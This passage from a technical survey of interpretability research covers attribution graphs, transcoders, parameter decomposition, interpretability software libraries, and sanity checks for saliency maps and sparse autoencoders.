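The sum is exact for the target's input, but the target feature outputs zero when that input is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5. Removing A, whose edge is 2.0, lowers the input to 1.0, so the output falls from 3.0 to zero, which is more than A's edge.

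In 2018, Olah and his co-authors trusted attribution only between adjacent layers, where credit doesn't depend on a path. In the local replacement model, credit doesn't depend on a path for direct connections between features in distant layers either. The idea predates Ameisen and colleagues, who credit the core logic of their graphs to Dunefsky and colleagues. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* also combined autoencoders and transcoders in GPT-2 small to compute nodes' effects without a linear approximation.

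Zero is also a more natural baseline for features than for attention heads. Only about a hundred of the millions of features are active at each token position, so nearly every feature is usually zero.

### Input tokens as starting nodes

An attribution graph starts from the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and from error nodes, none of which have incoming edges. Features lie between these and the output nodes, which are the logits of likely next tokens. Circuit researchers had stopped scoring input tokens, but attribution graphs include them again as nodes, along with the intermediate steps between them and the output.

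To measure how much a token influences the answer, Ameisen and colleagues add up the paths of every length from one to the other. They first replace the edges with their absolute values and scale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If this matrix is $A$, the total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Taking absolute values discards the signs, so a token that suppresses the answer can count as much as one that promotes it. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the answer came from tokens and the rest from errors. With separate transcoders for each layer, the tokens' share fell to 37%. Pruning the graph by influence typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

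One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote their first letter, and those lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has two paths that together give 95. One estimates the sum, and the other combines the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5.

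### How well interventions confirmed the graphs

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so its predictions about the original model need separate tests. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. In their case studies, the effects were usually in the expected direction. When they suppressed the features for a final digit of 6 in the addition problem, the answer became 98, which has the correct tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92.

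They summarise the wider checks with correlations, which don't show what share of graphs was confirmed. Across pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, and one layer later the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the effects differed more in size than in direction.

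The case studies were also fairly lenient tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, looked mainly at the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best. They froze attention patterns during the interventions, so neither the graph nor the test would show an effect that depends on attention.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious gap comes from freezing attention. A graph can show that information moved from one token to a later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier one. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, which a saliency map could also have shown. The graph leaves out the more interesting step, in which induction heads attend to "Sally" because it came after the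 previous "Aunt". Earlier circuit work had explained that step, and Ameisen and colleagues call its loss a regression.

Error nodes can also obscure the computation. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's behavior. In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey et al.), features for known people suppress other features that make the model decline to answer. To find the suppressed features, the researchers compared a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". They expect such comparisons to remain important, so researchers still need the matched prompts used in activation patching, even though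 they can draw a graph from a single prompt.

The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. So they group related features by hand, which takes time and probably loses information.

### Weights without a prompt

Each edge in a graph applies to one prompt. The original circuits work aimed for explanations in terms of weights, which hold for every input, and transcoders offer something similar. For the route through the residual stream alone, the weight between two features is the dot product of the vectors the source writes and the vector the target reads. This "virtual weight" is the same on every prompt.

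In practice, these weights were hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues got results that were easier to interpret by multiplying each weight by the source feature's activation, averaged over many prompts and counted only where the target feature was also active. This reduces the weight between features that are never active together to zero.

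This makes the analysis depend on activations again, which the 2020 circuits work aimed to avoid. It also tends to hide inhibition, because two features are rarely active together when one reliably suppresses the other.

### Replications on open models

Several groups have since built their own versions, and an open-source library, circuit-tracer, lets anyone draw graphs for a few open models. Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda and colleagues from several organizations report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. For "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model activates features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", but it also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, researchers found features that mark the ends of clauses.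 Changing these features altered how the model continued ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file".

The replications also exposed a problem that stems more from transcoders than from attribution. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain lookup tables, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues think that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes because they are trained to preserve information, not geometry. They compare the graphs to execution traces, which record how a model computed 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. Goodfire's graphs for GPT-2 on the greater-than task likewise contained many features that each respond only to a narrow range of years, and the graphs differed somewhat from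 the earlier circuit.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, May 2026) tries to fill the gap in attention without training a transcoder. Its method starts from the answer's logit and divides credit among the components that produced it, then among the components that fed those, until all the credit reaches the input tokens. Credit also passes back through the attention scores, which attribution graphs keep frozen. Total credit is conserved apart from a small correction, so the method closely resembles layer-wise relevance propagation.

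On the indirect object task, the correct name received the most credit on 97% of prompts in GPT-2 small. The repeated name kept strong credit at its first mention but lost it at the second, which fits the known circuit. Chen and colleagues present these token scores as a result in their own right, so their circuit method also produces an input attribution. They evaluated only this task, whose circuit other researchers had already worked out.

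### Back to neurons

The case for learned features depends partly on a comparison in which neurons performed badly. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that this comparison had used the wrong neurons. Marks and colleagues had counted any coordinate of a layer's output vector as a neuron, but an MLP layer's actual neurons come one step earlier, before the matrix that writes their values to the residual stream.

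For example, if only one neuron is active, with value 2, and it writes in the direction (0.3, −0.5, 0.4), the layer's output is (0.6, −1.0, 0.8). All three output coordinates are nonzero, and a real model has thousands of them. The activation function also acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that output coordinates lack.

On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features on the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues also repeated the companion paper's experiment on a city, its state and the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that represent the step from city to state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. Unlike autoencoder features, neurons require no extra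 training and leave no error nodes.

This weakens the argument that circuits need learned features to be small, but not the argument that features are easier for people to understand than neurons. In the 18-layer model, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability, even when Ameisen and colleagues counted only strong neuron activations. The human ratings from 2024 are less informative here, because Marks and colleagues drew their "neurons" partly from attention outputs and the residual stream. A circuit of 200 neurons may be small enough to study but still be hard to interpret.

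### Decomposing the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) object to transcoders for another reason. A transcoder computes its outputs with functions of a different form from the network's own, which makes its features hard to relate to the network's weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices, each the product of one column and one row, plus a small remainder. The aim is to need only a few of these matrices to process any single input.

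The first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used gradient attributions to estimate which pieces are necessary for each input. Its successors test necessity by ablation. A second network predicts an importance between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. During training, the method scales every piece by a factor between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A piece with an importance of 0 must therefore be wholly or partly removable, in any combination with others, without changing the output. The 2026 version also searches for the combinations that change the output most.

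Braun and colleagues describe the first successor as more scalable than the original. The new requirement would also be difficult to check with gradients. Suppose two pieces contribute $A = B = 1$ and the output is $\min(1, A + B)$. Both gradients are zero, so both pieces would seem unnecessary if judged by gradients, although removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. This is the saturation problem again, and ablating combinations of pieces exposes it directly.

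Removing all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once isn't enough either. If two pieces contribute +1 and −1 to the output, removing both leaves it unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 1. Both count as important under the stricter rule.

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than the models others have studied with transcoders. By their measurements, the method needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for the same accuracy, and the pieces were about as interpretable. Some pieces of the attention layers spanned several heads. The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. The method still uses gradients to search for the most damaging ablations. Once it has found the pieces, Braun and colleagues connect them in attribution graphs.

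## Software: from Captum to TransformerLens, NNsight and circuit-tracer

Most of the borrowing between attribution and circuit research involved formulas from papers rather than code. Captum, an attribution library, can score hidden layers as well as inputs, and can reproduce attribution patching in a few lines of code. Circuit researchers still wrote their own libraries for experiments that change a model's activations while it runs. The two kinds of library mainly share PyTorch, the machine learning framework they run on.

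### Captum's three kinds of attribution

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the library of the same name, which Facebook AI developed because existing collections of attribution methods had poor support for PyTorch. The paper sorts the methods into three groups.

| Group | What receives a score | What the score explains |
|---|---|---|
| Primary attribution | Each part of the input | The model's output |
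| Layer attribution | Each neuron in a chosen hidden layer | The model's output |
| Neuron attribution | Each part of the input | The activation of one hidden neuron |

In Captum, only layer attribution scores model components. Despite its name, neuron attribution scores pixels or tokens, and its result always has the same size as the input, according to the *Base Classes* documentation.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues write that in most cases the layer and neuron methods are "slight modifications" of the primary ones. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, for example, defines layer gradient times activation as the hidden-layer analogue of gradient times input. Several of the methods in Captum's *Layer Attribution* compute quantities that circuit researchers also use.

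| Captum class | What it computes | Counterpart in circuit research |
|---|---|---|
| LayerGradientXActivation | Activation times gradient | Attribution patching with a replacement value of zero, apart from the sign |
| LayerIntegratedGradients | Change in activation times the average gradient over blended activations | The version of integrated gradients that Marks and colleagues use |
| InternalInfluence | Average gradient over blended inputs | The average gradient in EAP-IG |
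| LayerFeatureAblation | Change in output when another value replaces the activation | Activation patching and ablation |
| LayerLRP | Relevance of each neuron | RelP, which uses relevance per unit of activation |

Captum's InternalInfluence implements the 2018 method of Leino and colleagues. If it interpolates between the embeddings of two matched prompts, multiplying its result for a component by the change in that component's activation gives the component's EAP-IG score. This mathematical correspondence doesn't show that anyone in circuit research started from Captum's code.

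Most of the examples in the 2020 paper concern inputs, such as the words in a film review, but one scores hidden neurons. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained a small network to predict house prices and found that the conductance of the ten neurons in its last linear layer lined up with the layer's weights. This is a reasonable check of the code, but it reveals little about the network, because a neuron so close to the output contributes essentially its activation times its weight.

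### Lucid and the early circuits work

The circuits researchers made their synthetic images of channels with Lucid, their own early library, which Olah and his colleagues at Google wrote for TensorFlow, a rival to PyTorch. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* attached notebooks to its diagrams, with code for attribution between hidden layers that readers could run and adapt to other models. So in 2018, the same small body of code covered both feature visualisation and gradient attribution.

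The two were separate again once researchers moved to PyTorch. *TorchEsegeta* (2021), a framework for explaining image models, draws on seven existing packages, including Captum and Lucent (the PyTorch version of Lucid).

### What patching needs from software

An attribution call takes an input and returns scores. For a patching experiment, researchers must be able to look up any activation by name, save its value from one run, and write that value into another run while the model is computing. PyTorch's basic mechanism for this is the hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a particular module runs and that can read or replace the module's output.

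Captum supports one simple form of patching through LayerFeatureAblation, which replaces values in a layer with values the user supplies, or with zeros by default. If the input is the corrupted prompt and the replacements are clean activations, this is a denoising patch. The score is the unpatched output minus the patched output, so a patch that raises the logit difference from −3 to +1.5 scores −4.5.

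By default it replaces one number at a time. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 numbers per token at each layer, so a 14-token prompt takes 10,752 replacements for one layer. A mask that groups the numbers at each token reduces this to 14. But each call covers one layer and returns only the change in the output, so patching two layers together or seeing how a patch changes the attention of a later head requires different tools.

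Nanda's library, TransformerLens, was built for such experiments. Its `run_with_cache` method returns the logits and a dictionary of activations, and `run_with_hooks` runs the model with functions that can edit activations during the forward pass. Each activation has a name, such as `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` for the attention weights in the first layer. The named activations are often intermediate values inside a module, which an ordinary PyTorch hook on the module's output would not reach.

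In its first two major versions, TransformerLens reimplemented every supported model in one common form, called HookedTransformer. Code written for one model then worked on the others, but someone had to add each new architecture by hand, and any difference from the original implementation was a potential bug.

HookedTransformer also rewrites a model's weights when it loads them. These changes leave the predicted probabilities the same but alter the activations, which can affect an ablation. For example, an attention head may add a constant bias to every value vector it computes. The attention weights sum to 1, so this bias adds the same amount to the head's output on every prompt. One of the rewriting steps moves this constant from the head to the layer's output bias. After this step, zeroing the head no longer removes the constant. Two researchers could therefore both report "zero ablation"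 of the same head and get different results.

NNsight doesn't require models to be reimplemented in a common format. Researchers write ordinary PyTorch operations inside a block of code called a tracing context, where they can read and change the inputs and outputs of every module in the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) compares the same intervention in standard PyTorch, where the researcher has to define a hook for each place, and in NNsight, where it takes only a few lines inside the block. NNsight converts those lines into a graph of operations, which it can send to NDIF, a remote service that hosts large models. NDIF divides a model among several GPUs, runs the intervention and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Researchers can therefore use patching on models too large for their own hardware.

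*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes interventions in a configuration format, so researchers can share a modified model as well as the code that modified it. An intervention can also have trainable parameters, for instance to learn which direction in an activation to overwrite. Geiger and Potts, who co-wrote *pyvene*, had also co-written the 2020 study behind the term "interchange intervention", so pyvene comes from the causal line of work that led to patching.

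### Attribution patching in both styles

Attribution patching needs no overwriting, only stored activations and gradients. Written with hooks, the denoising version looks like this:

```
clean, corr, grad = {}, {}, {}

with forward_hooks(places, store_in=clean):
    model(clean_prompt)

with forward_hooks(places, store_in=corr), \
     backward_hooks(places, store_in=grad):
    metric(model(corrupted_prompt)).backward()

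for p in places:
    score[p] = ((clean[p] - corr[p]) * grad[p]).sum()
```

The two blocks are the clean and corrupted runs, and the last line is the formula from Nanda's post.

In Captum, the same calculation uses two layer methods. The function `metric_of_model` runs the model on a prompt and returns the logit difference.

```
activation = LayerActivation(metric_of_model, layer)
gradient = LayerGradientXActivation(metric_of_model, layer,
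                                    multiply_by_inputs=False)

clean = activation.attribute(clean_prompt)
corr = activation.attribute(corrupted_prompt)
slope = gradient.attribute(corrupted_prompt)

score = ((clean - corr) * slope).sum()
```

For the same model, layer, prompts and metric, the two programs give the same score, up to rounding. The Captum version runs the corrupted prompt twice, once for its activations and once for the gradient, so it takes about as much compute as five forward passes instead of four. Both Captum methods also accept a list of layers, so one set of calls can cover the whole network.

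The setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` is necessary because Captum otherwise multiplies the gradient by the activation itself. In the earlier example, a head's output was (0, 1) on the corrupted prompt and (2, 0.5) on the clean one, with a gradient of (0.3, −0.4). Attribution patching gives +0.8, but Captum's default setting on the corrupted prompt gives −0.4.

The hook version is more convenient for individual heads and attention weights, because Captum scores the input or output of a PyTorch module, and many implementations don't make these parts separate modules. HookedTransformer avoids this problem by making each named place a small module that returns its input unchanged. In principle, a researcher could apply Captum's layer methods to a TransformerLens model and score the attention weights directly.

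### Packages for language models

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani et al., 2023) describes features added to Captum for models that generate text. These features score parts of the prompt by their effect on the generated text, so they continue the older practice of input attribution on newer models. Captum's layer methods remain available in a separate part of the library.

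Inseq, a toolkit for text-generating models that Miglani and colleagues cite, takes many of its attribution methods from Captum. Its first author, Gabriele Sarti, is one of the clearest personal links between the two fields. In February 2026, Sarti lectured on attribution to "Inputs and Model Components" in a class taught by David Bau, a co-author of the causal tracing paper (Sarti, 2026). *Interpreto* (2025), a newer explainability library for transformers, cites both Captum and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring sparse autoencoder features.

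Participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic developed circuit-tracer, a library for generating attribution graphs. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it initially supported one Gemma and one Llama model with a separate transcoder for each layer, and later added a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and cross-layer transcoders. Although each edge in its graphs is an activation times a gradient, the original release was built on TransformerLens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, independently released Attribute, a library for the same purpose. Users can also generate graphs on Neuronpedia without installing anything, and had made over 7,000 by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote.

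### Dependencies and maintenance in 2026

Inseq depends on Captum, and the original circuit-tracer depends on TransformerLens, so each dependency stays within its own tradition. The package index depscope lists 22 dependencies for *transformer-lens* 3.1.0, including PyTorch and Transformers, Hugging Face's library of language models, but not Captum. They also include lit-nlp, a visual tool from Google whose features include saliency maps, so the separation from attribution software isn't quite complete. Otherwise, Captum and the patching libraries share PyTorch's hooks and its automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients. This is weak evidence of descent, since PyTorch users rely on the same gradient code to train networks.

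*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a change to the library's design in April 2026. A new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps Hugging Face's own implementation of a model and attaches named hooks to it through an adapter for each architecture. At release it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, whereas version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families. Automatic tests compare each adapted model's outputs with those of the original.

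The new loader does not rewrite the weights by default, so researchers reproducing older results may have to turn this processing back on, particularly for ablations like the one above. HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. At release, the new loader could not yet load one model across several GPUs. Larson, who became the primary maintainer in February 2026, planned to add this within about three months.

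NNsight had added a tutorial on attribution patching by May 2024, according to its changelog. In January 2026, Neuronpedia announced new circuit-tracing features and a collaboration with NDIF. A post that April covered circuit tracing with attention, which was frozen in the original attribution graphs.

Captum is still available for current versions of PyTorch. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes version 0.9.0, which requires PyTorch 2.3 or later, and states that the developers have retired Captum Insights, the interactive tool for viewing attributions. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* includes notes for the previous version, which highlight better attribution to prompts and new influence functions, which score training examples. Researchers who want to score a model's internal components mostly have separate packages to choose from.

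## Tests of explanations: from saliency maps to circuits and sparse autoencoders

Captum and TransformerLens run on a network with random weights just as they do on a trained one. The scores have the same format and can look just as convincing, even though the random network has learned nothing. In 2018, attribution researchers made comparing the two a test of explanations, and in 2025 another group applied the test to sparse autoencoders, citing the original. Other tests of circuits resemble older attribution tests, but the connection is harder to document.

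### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a classifier. A map that seems to explain a prediction may therefore only show where the edges are. The paper proposed two tests that don't depend on how the map looks.

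The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares a network's saliency map before and after its trained weights are replaced with random ones. If the two maps are similar, the method cannot be showing what the network learned. The paper randomises the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and separately randomises one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. It compares the maps using the rank correlation between pixel scores, with and without their signs, and two measures of image similarity.

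The second test used a new network trained on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same saliency maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot be explaining the relationship between images and labels.

| Method | How it works | Result |
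|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their gradients | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at every ReLU | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the two previous maps | Fails |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply a slope by the input or its distance from a baseline | Mixed |

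The mixed results for those two methods matter most here because circuit researchers later adopted both. The correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. But the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible several steps later, and the correlation between absolute scores stayed high.

The picture stays recognizable with random weights because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 8 and 1, and random weights give them gradients of 0.5, −0.4, −0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0, 0, −4.8 and 0.3. With almost any gradients, the bright pixel dominates and the black background stays blank, even when the signs are meaningless.

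Attribution patching has a similar weakness. A component whose activation changes a lot between the two prompts can get a large absolute score even if the gradient is mostly noise. Patching the highest-scoring components directly would expose the error.

### What a failed test shows

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Passing it is not sufficient, because a method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights did.

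Failure on the test is hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that an untrained convolutional network already represents images in a non-trivial way, so a map that doesn't depend on the weights could still reflect the architecture. Randomising from the top down also leaves the early layers trained until the last steps. If those layers respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the sky, even an accurate map of the partly randomised network might keep some of the bird's outline. The result for integrated gradients also depends on whether one compares signed or absolute scores.

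Some researchers responded by changing the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation by making the possible classes compete for each pixel. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, gradient times input still showed the shape of a handwritten 3, but the modified version did not. The change fixes this failure, but a method designed to pass a necessary test still needs other evidence that the pixels it keeps are the right ones.

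### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cite Adebayo and colleagues for the idea of comparing a method's output on trained and random models. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of these models had their trained weights, some had their initial weights from before training, and some had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word gave the model a different input each time it appeared.

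They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. On standard measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, the trained and random models were also broadly closer to each other than either was to the control.

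Part of the explanation may be that random layers preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose a token's embedding is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active but have new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues found one feature for the word "papers" and another for "trainers". A feature that responds to a single word should be easy to describe, although the language model's description of the "trainers" feature also wrongly included units of measurement and abbreviations.

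The trained model's features were different, though. One responded to words about economic development, including "Development" and "Authority". The spread of features' activity over different tokens increased with depth in trained models, but it was generally smaller in random models and did not grow in the same way.

This failure differs from that of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same when the weights changed. Here the features changed, but the score researchers use to judge them hardly did. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders have found learned computation. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

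Some earlier results pointed the other way. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that language is unusual because individual words are both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

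### Random directions as a baseline

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. One baseline froze the decoder at random directions, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Everything else was trained as usual on activations from Gemma-2-2B.

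The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The editing test replaces some features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo", for example, and checks whether this changes the country the model gives without changing the language.

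But the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen baseline, which isn't very random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. A unit vector that turns this far can have a component of 0.6 along a direction perpendicular to its original one, which is a lot of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

Autoencoders with a fully frozen decoder or encoder did worse on some tests. At one sparsity setting, a trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen one 79%, but freezing the decoder reduced this to 58% and freezing the encoder to 60%. Scores for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. On detecting concepts, however, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as a trained one. With more than 73,000 features to choose from,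 some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The synthetic experiment is more damaging. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features, at least in data of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. They cite Heap and colleagues, but not the 2018 paper whose title theirs echoes.

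*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds an upper reference point to its synthetic tests, a perfect autoencoder built from the known features. The tests also include autoencoders with random weights, one with shuffled feature directions, and 35 trained in the usual way. A benchmark that doesn't score the perfect autoencoder well above the random ones is of little use for comparing the trained ones.

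### From rationales to circuits

A random baseline tests whether a method responds to what the network learned. Researchers also want to know whether a particular explanation has picked out the right parts. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for rationales, the words in a text that supposedly justify a classifier's answer. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale:

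$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

A model might classify a film review as "positive" with probability 0.9, which falls to 0.3 when the rationale is removed and to 0.85 when only the rationale is kept. The rationale's comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score.

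Wang and colleagues used similar comparisons for their indirect object circuit in 2022. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, with everything outside the circuit ablated. The circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$, which corresponds to sufficiency. It is complete if, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$$

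Completeness here requires the circuit and the model to behave in the same way when the same parts $K$ are removed from both. This is unrelated to the other meaning of "completeness", that scores add up to a total. When $K$ is the entire circuit, removing it from the model must leave no more of the behaviour than ablating everything does, which is the counterpart of comprehensiveness.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small show why the smaller subsets matter too. A circuit that left them out could still be faithful, but removing the name movers would reduce its performance far more than the full model's, so it would fail the completeness test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can check only some of them.

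The formulas match closely, but this doesn't show that one came from the other. Removing a part and running a part on its own are obvious tests, and two groups could easily have thought of them separately. Li and Subramani introduce necessity and sufficiency with a citation to Shi and colleagues (2024), who proposed statistical tests for circuits. The connection with rationales is best treated as a resemblance, unlike the integrated gradients case. Both sets of scores share the practical problem that the result depends on what replaces the missing parts.

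### Limits on what the scores can determine

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that certain input attribution methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. The theorem covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that are both complete in the older sense and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. It holds if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks.

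An example with one input, a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1 shows how this can happen. One model computes $f(x) = x$. Another rises with a slope of 3 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1 to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so any complete method has to give the input a score of 1 in both models. Yet increasing the input slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. The plain gradient, which is not complete, differs in sign between the two models at that point.

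The $x$ in this example could be the output of an attention head instead of a pixel, with value 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Integrated gradients over that activation would give 1 in both networks. This score correctly predicts the effect of a patch, but not whether amplifying the head would help or hurt. The same reasoning therefore applies to component scores that are complete and linear, as long as the part of the network above the component is flexible enough.

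The theorem doesn't cover activation patching, because the effects of separate patches needn't add up. But patching has a similar limit, because measuring the effect of one swap doesn't reveal the effect of a different intervention. Attribution graphs avoid this problem for the input to each feature, where the local replacement model is linear by construction. The results then apply to the replacement model, though, and not necessarily to the original.

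In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether circuit research leads to a unique explanation. They trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They used two strategies to look for explanations in the form of logic gates.

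In the first strategy, researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then interpret its neurons. Several circuits reproduced the answers without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In the second strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps, checking the match by swapping values between inputs in both the algorithm and the network. More than one algorithm matched perfectly, and the same algorithm could match different groups of neurons.

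It is easy to build a network with this problem. XOR equals "A or B" minus "A and B", but it also equals "A and not B" plus "B and not A". Suppose a network has four neurons that compute these four expressions. It averages the two resulting values for XOR and answers 1 if the average is above 0.25. If we zero either pair of neurons, the average is 0 or 0.5, so the remaining pair still gives every answer correctly. Each pair is therefore a perfect circuit, though the two share no neurons and use different algorithms. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject both, because removing one pair from the whole network leaves the other working. But stricter criteria don't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that many of the incompatible circuits found by Méloux and colleagues were both faithful and minimal.

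Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the scores can fail for a broad class of models, but the proof does not show how often they fail in practice. Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively, which nobody can do on GPT-2. A unique explanation seems unlikely in larger networks too, because they contain many more possible circuits and some are known to have backups, but this is an extrapolation. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that predicts what an intervention will do may be useful even if another predicts it equally well.

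### Consistency and specificity

In May 2026, Li and Subramani tested circuits for two properties that necessity and sufficiency do not cover. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter on different examples of a task, and it should be specific to that task.

For each task, they took 1,000 examples and selected the 10% of components with the highest scores on each example. The task's circuit was made up of the components that appeared in at least half of these sets. They then calculated what share of each example's set belonged to the circuit.

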